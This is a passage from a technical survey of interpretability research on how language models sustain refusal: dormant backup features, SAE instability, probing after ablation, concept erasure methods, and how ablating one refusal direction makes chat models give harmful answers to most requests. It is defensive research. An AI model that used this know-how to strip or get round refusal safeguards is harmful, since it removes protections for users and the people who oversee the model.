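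For Gemma, this is the most direct evidence that the features are related to refusal. It would be stronger with a control that forced on unrelated features equally hard, since a large enough push at that token might produce many kinds of strange answers. The test also activated the features at a token where most of Gemma's are normally inactive. Llama's features usually activate at the start-of-text token, but forcing them on did not produce a clear refusal. The evidence that the features cause refusal is therefore weakest in Llama, even though it has the clearest pattern of where they activate.

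### Harm features upstream of refusal

If some dormant features do compensate, Yeo and colleagues found a plausible trigger for them in the signal for harm. They identified features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated the few features common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features, which tended to respond to particular kinds of harmful content.

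Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of a hundred times as many features lowered it by 5% and 19%. The probability that the model's response would begin with "I", as refusals usually do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama when the harm features were suppressed, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets. The harm features therefore lie upstream of the refusal features, and ablating only the refusal features may leave in place a harm signal that can still affect other features.

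This doesn't yet explain why a backup would be silent in the intact model, where the harm signal is also present. The backup must respond to harm that the primary refusal features have failed to deal with. A simple rule with that property is

backup = max(0, harm − primary)

With harm and primary both at 1, the backup is 0. Ablating the primary feature raises the backup to 1. On a harmless request, harm is 0 and the backup stays at 0 whether or not the primary feature is working. This is a version of the self-repair equation from the factual-recall experiments, with harm as the input. If the dormant features are instead reacting to a disturbed activation, the content of the request should matter much less. The two explanations make different predictions:

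| Ablation | Request | If dormant features compensate | If they react to disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary refusal features | harmful | on | on |
| Primary refusal features | harmless | off | on |
| Random features, equal damage | harmful | off | on |

The result in the second row is known in advance for the start-of-text token. Because this token comes before the request, the same ablation must produce the same activations there whether the request is harmful or harmless. The harm signal therefore can't explain most of Llama's redundant features. It could still trigger features that switch on later in the prompt, as many of Gemma's do.

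Another finding from Yeo and colleagues counts against the simple rule. They compared blunt harmful requests, which the models refused, with reworded versions that the models answered. In Llama, the rewording lowered the refusal features by 40% but the harm features by only 10%. Under the rule, a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal should have activated the backups and restored refusal, yet Llama answered. Perhaps the backups depend on a part of the harm signal that the rewording removed. Gemma's harm features fell by 49%, so its result fits the rule better.

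Agarwal (2026) reports in a blog post, *Decapitating the Hydra*, that new refusal features became active when she added a harm signal and disabled the primary refusal features. The post gives no sample sizes or controls.

Ablating refusal features can also weaken other refusal features or switch them off. Prakash and colleagues found one set of features linked to refusal, then searched for more. In Llama, ablating the later set switched off 12% of the active features in the earlier set and reduced the activity of the others by 81% on average. In Gemma, it switched off only 3% and left the rest unchanged. Ablating the earlier set switched off 10% of the later set in Llama and all of it in Gemma. An ablation can therefore activate some refusal features while silencing others, so the number of newly active features is a poor measure of the net effect on refusal.

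### Different SAEs find different dormant features

Whether a feature counts as dormant also depends on the SAE. Suppose that in the intact model an activation is (8, 0), and that after an ablation it is (8, 3). One SAE has the dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both describe the two activations exactly:

| Dictionary vectors | Feature activations before | Feature activations after |
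|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 8 and 0 | 8 and 3 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 5 and 5 | 7.5 and 2.5 |

The model did the same thing in both cases, but with the first dictionary a dormant feature has switched on, while with the other both features were active all along and their strengths have changed.

Real SAEs differ in this way even when researchers train them on the same data. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random starting points, or seeds, share only about 30% of their features. Prakash and colleagues cite this result as a limitation and recommend repeating their analysis with several SAEs. Delisle and Tan found more overlap in their own SAEs, between 44% and 68% across ten models, counting two features as shared if the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.7.

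The overlap was especially poor for features tied to the start-of-text token. In Delisle and Tan's Llama SAEs, which did include that token in training, 62 features fired almost exclusively there, and only 3% of them recurred with another seed. The second toy dictionary shows why. It represents (8, 0) as the sum of (4, 3) and (4, −3), whose vertical parts cancel. Many other pairs would work equally well, so each training run can settle on a different one. Zeroing (4, 3) leaves (4, −3), which has half the original signal and a vertical part that the activation never had. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated these two effects, the uncancelled part alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from ablating the most important features. A large ablation effect therefore does not show that a feature represents anything the model uses.

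In Gemma-2-2B the most important features were much more stable, with 87% of the top 50 recurring, which is another reason to give Gemma's results more weight than Llama's. Delisle and Tan also cite evidence that the subspaces spanned by groups of features recur more reliably than individual features. If a replication with new SAEs found activity appearing in the same subspace after the ablation, that would support compensation even if no individual features matched.

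He et al. point out a related artefact in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. A feature can be at zero because others are stronger, and removing those at an earlier layer could make it active without any change in its own signal. The released version of Llama Scope avoids this by applying the same fixed threshold to each feature independently. Yeo et al. nevertheless describe Llama Scope as keeping a fixed number, so anyone repeating the experiment should confirm which version they are running.

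The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs for these two models were trained on the base models, before the training that teaches a model to refuse. Yeo and colleagues tested whether this matters by training some of the Gemma SAEs further on chat data. The refusal direction reconstructed by the original SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for the retrained SAEs. Part of the refusal signal may therefore lie in the reconstruction error, which Prakash and colleagues add back after each ablation. Refusal sustained by that error would look like compensation, although it would not by itself activate a silent feature.

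The two versions of the study also differ on one set of results. Prakash and colleagues left out the inactive features, added others that a statistical model had linked to the remaining ones, and ablated this new set. For Llama, the preprint (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful answers on 61% of prompts after ablating 1,509 features, while the conference paper reports 57% after ablating 556. For Gemma, both versions report 31%, but with 3,178 features in the preprint and 2,702 in the conference paper. The counts of inactive features and the drops to 103 and 372 prompts are the same in both, so the difference does not affect the central finding.

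Sets of very different sizes gave similar results, so the experiment only weakly determines which features refusal depends on. Gemma's 31% is close to the 33% from the original set, even though the ablation no longer included the inactive features. Ablating other active features had almost the same effect. So the dormant features were needed only in combination with the particular set that Prakash and colleagues first ablated.

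Both models are small by current standards, and they already differ in how many features refusal involves, where the dormant ones switch on and what happens when someone forces them on. Prakash and colleagues say that larger models remain to be tested. It is also unclear whether compensation among refusal features would weaken in larger models, as it did for name retrieval in the Pythia models.

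## Re-probing a model after each ablation

Prakash and colleagues used a fixed SAE to look for newly active features, so they could have missed any signal that its dictionary does not describe. Re-probing does not depend on a dictionary. Researchers run the edited model again and train new classifiers, called probes, on the new activations. A probe is usually linear, which means that it predicts a class from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation.

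### The loop

The examiner needs prompts with and without some property, and a label for each. With formal letters and casual notes as the example, the procedure is:

1. Fit a probe at one layer of the intact model and check it on letters and notes that it was not trained on.
2. Ablate the direction that the probe found.
3. Run the model again with the ablation in place, and record the new activations at that layer and every later one.
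4. Fit new probes to those activations.
5. If a new probe succeeds, ablate its direction too and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.
6. Repeat from step 3 with all the ablations in place until a stopping rule applies.

The examiner should fix the stopping rule before starting, because some probe will succeed by chance given enough layers and rounds, and the examiner may be tempted to stop at a convenient result. The loop can end when no new probe beats its controls, when probes can read new directions but ablating them has no more effect than ablating random ones, or when the accumulated ablations have damaged unrelated abilities. The last outcome is inconclusive, because the model may have lost the behaviour through general damage.

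In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stopped removing directions once a linear probe scored within one point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common class. This rule is lax when the classes are unbalanced. In their data on names of people and places, the most common label was correct 86% of the time, so a probe could learn a good deal about the rare labels without gaining much accuracy.

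### Projection on stored activations

Probing after an edit began with research on gender bias in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words. One method of removing the bias erased each neutral word's component along the direction from "she" to "he". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested what remained in the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 of them predicted whether each of the others had leaned male or female with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the erasure. The labels came from the erased direction, so the classifier was recovering the erased value from the rest of the vector. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the method mostly hid the bias. Word embeddings have no later layers that could compensate for the edit, so the information was already redundant before the erasure.

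A year later, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe, projects every vector onto the probe's nullspace (the vectors its weights score as zero), then repeats with a new probe trained on the result. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

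INLP works on a stored set of vectors and never reruns the model. It can find a second linear signal that was present from the start. But if an examiner applies it to one layer of a language model, the stored activations from later layers still date from before the edit, so they can't show how those layers respond to it.

The number of rounds also doesn't reliably show how many separate signals there were. Suppose formal letters average (5, 5) and casual notes (2, 1), as in the earlier example, and the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves averages of (0, 5) and (0, 1), so the next probe can still tell the two apart. Erasing the difference of means would have made the averages equal in one step. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one such projection blocked linear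 probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations between words less.

### Why a second probe at the same layer finds nothing

Belrose and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one projection is enough. They proved that if two classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss (the penalty a probe minimises in training) than a constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

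If both classes have the same average activation, no linear probe can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A loss is convex if the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average. So for each class, the probe does no better than if it gave every member that class's average score. Because the probe is linear, the average score is the score of the average activation. Both classes therefore have the same average score, and always guessing that score would do at least as well as the probe. The converse also holds. If, for every convex loss, no linear probe can beat a constant guess, the class averages must be equal.

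In the letters-and-notes example, erasing the difference of means moved both averages to (0.8, −0.6). A second difference of means on the same data is therefore (0, 0), which has no direction. Repeating the calculation at the same layer on the same prompts will give this result regardless of what the model does afterward. New prompts make the check slightly more informative, because a clear remaining difference would show that the original prompts were unrepresentative.

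The guarantee covers expected loss but not accuracy. Suppose letters have a value of −1 three times out of four and +3 otherwise, while notes have +1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, yet the rule "negative means letter" is right 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. In this example, ranking letters below notes gives an AUROC of 56%, compared with 50% for chance.

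Averages can also match over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe may be unable to detect gender across a full set of biographies but still detect it among those of nurses. An examiner who erases formality across all topics should therefore also probe within single topics, such as complaints or invitations.

LEACE erases a concept by equalising the class averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, projects them, and then reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasing a concept by ordinary steering is a special case of this that applies when the activations already have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so ordinary projection usually changes them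 more than necessary.

### A signal that appears only when the model runs again

A toy network shows why the loop needs new activations. Let class P be formal letters and class N casual notes. The first layer holds two numbers. The first, c, is 1 for letters and −1 for notes. The second, u, is +1 or −1 equally often for letters, and 0 for notes. A later layer computes

w = max(0, |u| − max(0, c))

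In the intact network, |u| and c are both 1 for a letter and both 0 for a note, so w is 0 in either case. The first probe finds c, and the examiner sets c to 0 for every text.

| State | Class | c | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | P | 1 | +1 or −1 | 0 |
| | N | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited first layer, stored later layer | P | 0 | +1 or −1 | 0 |
| | N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network run again after the edit | P | 0 | +1 or −1 | 1 |
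| | N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A logistic probe on the edited first layer cannot separate the classes, because u averages 0 in both. The stored value of w doesn't separate them either, but when the network runs again, w separates them perfectly. On letters, w therefore behaves like a dormant feature.

The probe still doesn't show whether w affects the network's output. Suppose the network adds a polite sign-off whenever c + w is at least 1. The sign-off then continues after the first ablation, because w has replaced c, and stops once the examiner ablates w too. Now suppose the sign-off depends only on c, so that w has no effect. The sign-off then stops after the first ablation. The probe results are the same in both networks at every stage, so the examiner has to ablate w to tell them apart.

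Belrose and colleagues use fresh activations at each layer in a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They warn that fitting erasers for every layer of the intact model and then applying them all at once may leave some of the concept in place, because each edit changes later layers' activations. They instead fit and apply an eraser at the first layer, compute the next layer from the edited activations, fit a new eraser there, and continue to the last layer. In the toy network, this would erase c, compute the new w, and then erase that too. Further training creates a similar problem, so *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) refits the eraser repeatedly while the network learns.

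### Signals that come back in real networks

Elazar and colleagues ran an early version of steps 3 and 4 on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They erased linear information about part of speech from one layer, ran the rest of the model, and trained new probes on all the later layers. When BERT could see the word in question, the new probes scored 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy after erasures in the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below it after erasures in later layers.

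When they hid the word from the model, however, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy after an erasure at the second layer. Always guessing the most common class gives 32%. One likely reason is that later layers can work out the part of speech again from a visible word, but have only the context when the word is hidden. They also left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, so later layers could have used information from those tokens.

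A signal can return sooner than this. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti et al., 2026) used LEACE to erase a galaxy's apparent size from the output of one block in a model that estimates galaxies' distances. The size was linearly readable again one layer later.

A signal that returns after an ablation is not necessarily a response to it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) erased one component of the activations in merged networks and then tracked it. When erased at depth 3 or 8, the component was back to 99% or 100% of its original size by the final layer. When erased at depth 20, with fewer layers left in which to recover, it returned to 84%. A control that displaced the activations equally far in another way showed no restoring effect specific to this direction. The paper attributes the recovery to later layers, which kept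 computing the component from inputs that the erasure had not touched.

To distinguish this kind of recomputation from a dormant signal, the examiner can measure how far apart the classes are in the intact run, at the same layer, along the direction that a new probe found. If they are equally far apart, the layer was already writing the signal before the ablation. If they are much closer together, or not apart at all, the ablation produced or strengthened the signal, as it does with w. The distance between the class averages is safer to compare than the probe's accuracy, because an edit that shifts every activation by the same amount can make the probe's threshold wrong without affecting the signal.

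New probes could also help answer the question McGrath and colleagues left open about attention layer 20 by testing directly for the features that layer 18 would have supplied.

### Controls

A linear probe has one weight for each number in an activation, often several thousand, so with only a few hundred prompts it can usually separate any two groups of training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Elazar and colleagues cite a finding by Hewitt and Liang that probes can score above chance even on linguistically meaningless labels. The examiner should therefore repeat the fitting with shuffled labels and judge every probe on held-out prompts. If all the letters in the data begin "Dear Sir", the held-out letters should include some that don't, to test whether the probe has learned only that phrase.

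The shuffling has to cover the whole search, including the choice of the best layer. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one would be 81%. Probes at neighbouring layers usually agree, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A fair test compares the best real score with the best score from each shuffled search. The final result should also come from prompts that the examiner didn't use to decide when to stop.

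Step 5 also needs a control, because almost any ablation does some harm. Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, erases a property, tests whether the model gets worse at its main task, and compares the drop in performance with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test on BERT with three erasure methods. The intact model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

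| Property erased | Method and number of projections | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP, 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Difference of means, 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE, 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP, 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Difference of means, 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE, 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random projections did more harm than targeted ones, so the loss of accuracy was no evidence that BERT had used these properties. BERT's activations have only 768 numbers, and hundreds of random projections leave very little of them. With the other two methods, targeted erasure did much more harm than random erasure, which is better evidence that BERT used the properties.

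But the random control can also be too weak. If activations varied equally in all 768 directions, 41 random ones would hold about 5% of the variation, and erasing them would barely disturb the model. The random edit should match the targeted one in size as well as in number of directions, as with the random features in the refusal experiment. The examiner should also refit the later probes after the random edit to check whether the same new direction appears.

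As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained the later layers. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' experiment on grammatical relations, restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97% after LEACE or the difference of means, but only to 87% after INLP, which had evidently removed other useful information. Because this check involves retraining, a full recovery doesn't prove that the erasure removed nothing else.

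Damage to unrelated abilities needs to be measured separately. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24. A researcher using only the older method would have attributed the whole increase to the missing part-of-speech information. Erasing a narrow property, such as the formality of letters, should hardly change the loss on unrelated text.

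An examiner can also test a new direction by adding it back. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) does this for image generators from which someone has tried to erase a concept. It compares the original model, the erased model, the erased model with a candidate signal added, and the erased model with a matched random signal added, using scenes that were not used to find the candidate. If the candidate restores the concept no more than the random signal does, the verdict is "not recovered at the tested sites", which is a narrower claim than saying the concept is gone.

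### False alarms

Even a probe that passes its controls may detect information that the model never uses. In BERT's last layer, Elazar and colleagues' probes identified where a phrase began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common class. When the researchers erased this information, word prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing it from BERT's middle layers made predictions somewhat worse when the word was hidden, so the model may use the information there and carry it to the last layer without using it again.

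Zhang and colleagues found that probe accuracy did not reliably predict the effect of ablating an attention head in the astronomy model. One head gave the best linear reading of a galaxy's size, but ablating it had a negligible effect on the distance estimate. The model did use size, since its estimates got much worse when the galaxy images were replaced with compact or blurred shapes, but the information was spread over several heads. Probes could read little about dust from another head, yet ablating that head removed most of the benefit the model got from images, particularly for dusty galaxies.

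When re-probing for refusal, the most likely false alarm is a probe that detects harmfulness instead. Experimenters often estimate a refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. A new probe fitted to the same contrast after an ablation will probably still separate the two, because a model that can still interpret a request has to represent its content. Yeo and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so this separation would not show that a dormant refusal signal has appeared. A better contrast keeps the kind of request the same and varies whether the model refuses.

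The harmful-harmless contrast can also be too narrow. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two small chat models, directions from that contrast controlled refusals of harmful requests but did not fully cover refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything. A new probe trained on the contrast could therefore falsely detect refusal when a request is harmful but the model isn't refusing it, and could miss refusals unrelated to harm.

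For refusal in general, they compared refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless question. This removes harmfulness from the contrast but introduces differences in wording. A probe fitted to these answers may recognise a phrase like "I cannot" that is already in the text, which is little evidence of the decision that produced it.

### Misses

Linear probes miss information that is encoded non-linearly. In the toy network, once the examiner has ablated both c and w, no linear probe finds anything at either layer, but the absolute value of u still separates letters from notes perfectly. If a later layer computed that absolute value, the signal would return. After the 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, a small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

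A single non-linear probe can miss information that remains after an edit. On the same word embeddings, another common type of non-linear classifier did no better than chance at detecting what the small network found. A powerful enough probe has the opposite problem, because it may compute the property from information that the model never combines. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can hide a concept from every non-linear probe while leaving the rest of the activation intact.

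The information may also be at a token that nobody probed. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) studied garden-path sentences such as "While Anna hunted the deer ran away", which readers first take to mean that Anna hunted the deer. Language models keep a trace of this first reading after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out. The experimenters tested whether the trace came from "the deer" by replacing the activations there with ones from a sentence where a comma prevents the misreading. Replacing the activations at the main clause instead left the trace largely intact. The model was retrieving the abandoned analysis from the earlier noun phrase, through attention, as it processed later text, so a probe on the latest tokens alone could have missed the source.

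Even at the right token, a single direction may not capture the trace. Shifting the noun phrase's activations along a probe's direction removed more of the trace than random shifts did in only three of seven models. In the other four, an examiner who ablated only the probe's direction would have seen no more effect than from ablating a random one, even though the model was using the information. In six of the seven models, shifting along the probe's direction removed less of the trace than replacing the activations completely.

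Prompts can also be too narrow. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tested image generators that start from noise and refine it in 50 steps. After one erasure method removed Van Gogh's style, the style came back when the edited model took over an image that the original model had refined for only 5 steps. The partial image may already have carried some of the style, so the edited model didn't necessarily produce it unaided. A language model is in a similar position whenever its context already contains part of an answer, and probes fitted only to bare requests would not cover that case.

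## How many independent routes to refusal a model has

Prakash and colleagues found features that switch on and seem to sustain refusal after other features are ablated. If refusal has such backups, it should be harder to stop, yet Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in 13 chat models by erasing a single direction.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated the single-direction test on four chat models with 200 harmful requests. The intact models gave harmful answers to between 1% and 2.5% of the requests. Erasing the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests raised the rate to 92% in Llama 3 8B, 91% in Gemma 2 2B, 66.5% in Llama 2 7B and 60% in Gemma 2 9B. They call ordinary refusal fail-open because the model complies when one part fails, whereas a fail-closed model would go on refusing.

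They conclude that any redundancy these models have does not protect refusal. The evidence is strongest in the two models that gave harmful answers to more than 90% of requests. In the other two, at least a third of requests still got no harmful answer. Some of those responses may have been refusals produced by another route and others may have been incoherent, but counting harmful answers can't distinguish between them.

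### Separate directions and separate routes

A model can have several refusal directions without having several routes to refusal, where a route is a chain of computation that can produce refusal by itself. Two directions are geometrically distinct if the cosine between them is well below 1. They are causally independent if changing the activation along one leaves the signal along the other unchanged. Refusal is functionally redundant if the model still refuses after losing one route.

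Three toy networks show how these properties can occur separately. Each adds a polite sign-off to formal letters and has two perpendicular directions, a and b. The values along both are 1 for formal letters and 0 for casual notes.

| Network | Sign-off appears if | Remove a from a letter | Remove b from a letter | Raise a to 2 in a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series: b copies a | b ≥ 1 | stops | stops | appears |
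| Joint: a and b arise separately | a + b ≥ 2 | stops | stops | appears |
| Parallel: a and b arise separately | a + b ≥ 1 | continues | continues | appears |

In all three networks, the directions are equally distinct and adding a produces the sign-off. Only removal shows that the parallel network is redundant. The joint network's directions are causally independent but not redundant, because the sign-off requires both. An experimenter can distinguish the joint network from the series network by removing a and measuring b, which falls to 0 in the series network and stays at 1 in the joint one.

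### Refusal cones

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed that several independent directions can control refusal and that these directions form "concept cones". Coalson and Hong describe how Wollschläger and colleagues search for a direction. The method adjusts the direction until adding it strongly promotes refusal and erasing it strongly suppresses refusal, whereas a difference of means only compares averages.

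A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basis directions with weights of zero or more. For example, the cone with basis (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). Any cone with more than one dimension contains infinitely many directions, so the number of refusal directions a search can find does not measure the number of independent routes.

Directions in a cone can also overlap, and an ablation of one then weakens the others. If a signal lies along r and an experimenter erases a different direction s, the share that remains along r is

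1 − (cosine of r and s)²

Erasing (0.6, 0.8) from a signal along (1, 0) therefore leaves 64% of it. Perpendicular directions avoid this overlap, but they can still depend on each other through later computation, as a and b do in the series network. According to Joad and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues introduced the term "representational independence" to explain why interventions on refusal directions have diverse effects.

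### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues looked for separate directions by comparing different reasons to refuse. They used eleven categories of request, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a difference of means between requests the model should decline and harmless ones.

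Many of the resulting directions were far apart. The direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of 0.40 with the one for crime and 0.13 with a general safety direction. The directions for crime and hate speech were much closer, with a cosine of 0.92. Sampling noise does not explain the gaps, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95.

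Much of the gaps may still come from differences in subject matter. An incomplete question differs from an ordinary one whether or not the model refuses it, and a difference of means will include that difference. Joad and colleagues also compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.10) to the usual one, which contrasts refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. This suggests that much of the usual direction relates to harm rather than refusal. The direction for refused harmless requests came from few examples and was less stable than the others, so the exact figure is uncertain.

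They then tested whether the eleven directions controlled refusal differently. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the intact model refused half of each. When they strongly added any one of the eleven directions to Gemma 2 9B, it refused at least 98% of the harmful requests and 88% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as the same one-dimensional control, and that the choice of direction mainly affects how the model words its refusal. Steering with randomly chosen SAE features instead of refusal features had much weaker and less regular effects.

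At full strength, the directions' effects could hardly have differed, since the model was refusing almost everything. Better evidence that their effects are similar is that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as the strength increased, whichever direction was added. But the directions for requests that were merely incomplete or unsupported worked more gradually. This may be because they only partly overlap with the crime direction. Adding a direction whose cosine with the crime direction is 0.40 moves the activation only 40% as far along the crime direction, so the same effect would require more strength.

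Ablation separated the directions much more clearly:

| Direction erased in Gemma 2 9B | Harmful requests refused (50% before) |
|---|---|
| Crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Four other safety-related directions | 4% to 15% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% |
| Unsupported, indeterminate and humanising requests | 45% |

The overlap formula predicts this pattern. If the refusal signal for harmful requests lay along the crime direction, erasing the hate speech direction would remove 84% of it, and erasing the direction for incomplete requests would remove 16%. Different directions therefore have nearly the same effect when added but not when removed, and removal is the relevant test for redundancy.

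In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, erasing the safety direction lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 50% to 38%, and across all eleven directions the model still refused between 35% and 64%. Joad and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant paths to refusal that survived the ablation. Incomplete ablation could produce the same figures, for instance if the direction was poorly estimated or if later layers added it back.

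Joad and colleagues also used SAEs to look for features shared by all the categories. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features in each of three Gemma layers that most distinguished refused requests from answered ones. In each layer, between 421 and 591 features appeared in all eleven lists. They describe these as a shared core, plus a long tail of features specific to certain topics or styles. Most of the categories used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, which probably inflated the overlap. The lists also depend on how often a feature fires in the intact model, so a dormant feature can't appear in them. The shared core is therefore evidence about which features normally accompany refusal, but it doesn't show what would take over if the core failed.

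### Steering dimensionality

Joad and colleagues compared single directions, while Wang and colleagues asked how many directions an experimenter has to control together to steer refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably cause it by addition and stop it by ablation. Control should improve as the experimenter adds dimensions up to this number, then level off. They counted an intervention as successful only if the answer changed as intended and stayed coherent.

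They tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One dimension was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and more dimensions added little. This conflicts with the weak ablation result that Joad and colleagues reported for the same Llama model. The two teams used different prompts, judges and estimates of the direction, any of which could explain the conflict. This is a reason not to treat either result as a fixed property of the model.

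Wang and colleagues computed their directions in three ways. The first averages the differences between paired harmful and harmless requests. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction that best fits all the differences, and principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference. All three methods worked in Qwen, but only averaging and SVD worked in Llama. Wang and colleagues infer that distinct directions can control refusal about equally well.

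Success with both averaging and SVD is weak evidence for independent routes to refusal. When the differences share a large average, the first SVD direction lies close to that average, so the two methods may have found nearly the same vector. PCA's success in Qwen is more informative because PCA subtracts the average first. But PCA can still recover the same direction if the pairs differ mainly in how far apart they are along it. Even clearly distinct directions could be successive points on one route, as in the toy network.

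When the prompt instead told the model to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In Llama, control by averaging levelled off after three dimensions, and ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also damaged coherence. Wang and colleagues took these directions from finished answers, and a better choice of five might have worked, so the failure doesn't prove that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions.

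The safety directions do not fully account for instructed refusal, so a model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still refuse when told to. But instructed refusal is not a backup for safety refusal, because a backup would have to respond to the harmful request itself, and instructed refusal depends on an instruction that ordinary harmful requests do not contain.

### Why erasing a direction can defeat a backup

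Single-direction ablation may succeed despite the evidence for backups because erasing r at every layer removes whatever any component writes along r, including what a backup writes. After an edit that only zeroes selected features, other features and later layers can still write along r. This explanation is an inference from how the edits work, not an experimental result.

Suppose part A normally writes 1 along r, and a later part B writes 1 along r only when A's contribution is missing. The network adds the polite sign-off if the final value along r is at least 1.

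| Edit | A writes | B writes | Final value along r | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Zero A | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Erase r at every layer | 1, then erased | 1, then erased | 0 | no |

B responds to both edits, but in the last row the projection also removes B's contribution. The network therefore has a backup for A but not for r. Prakash and colleagues would detect B with their feature ablations, and Arditi and colleagues would still stop the behaviour by projecting out one direction.

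The results for Gemma 2 2B fit this account. When Prakash and colleagues ablated features, the model gave harmful answers to about a third of their prompts, compared with 91% when Coalson and Hong erased a direction. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different prompts and the feature search may have missed features that mattered. The shared core that Joad and colleagues found also fits. The contributions of each category's refusal features added up to a vector close to that category's direction, with average cosines between 0.85 and 0.97, so many features write in much the same direction.

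Another explanation is that the projection removes the signal that would trigger a backup. The usual refusal direction probably also carries information about harm. Under the earlier rule, backup = max(0, harm − primary), the backup stays at 0 if erasing the direction sets both harm and primary to 0. In this case the backup never activates, whereas in the shared-direction account it activates, but the projection erases its output.

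An experimenter could distinguish these cases by recording what each component writes before the projection removes it. If later components write more along r than they do in the intact model, they are compensating and the projection is erasing what they add. If they don't, either their trigger is absent or the model has no backup. A first test could use the sign-off behaviour.

One result from Wang and colleagues counts against the shared-direction account. They erased their directions over only part of the network's depth, so later layers could write along them again, yet the models stopped refusing harmful requests. The backups may all lie within the part the projection covered, or the later layers may have lost the harm signal they needed. It is also possible that these models have no working backup, and that the dormant features Prakash and colleagues found were reacting to a disturbance.

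### Training a model to refuse without its main direction

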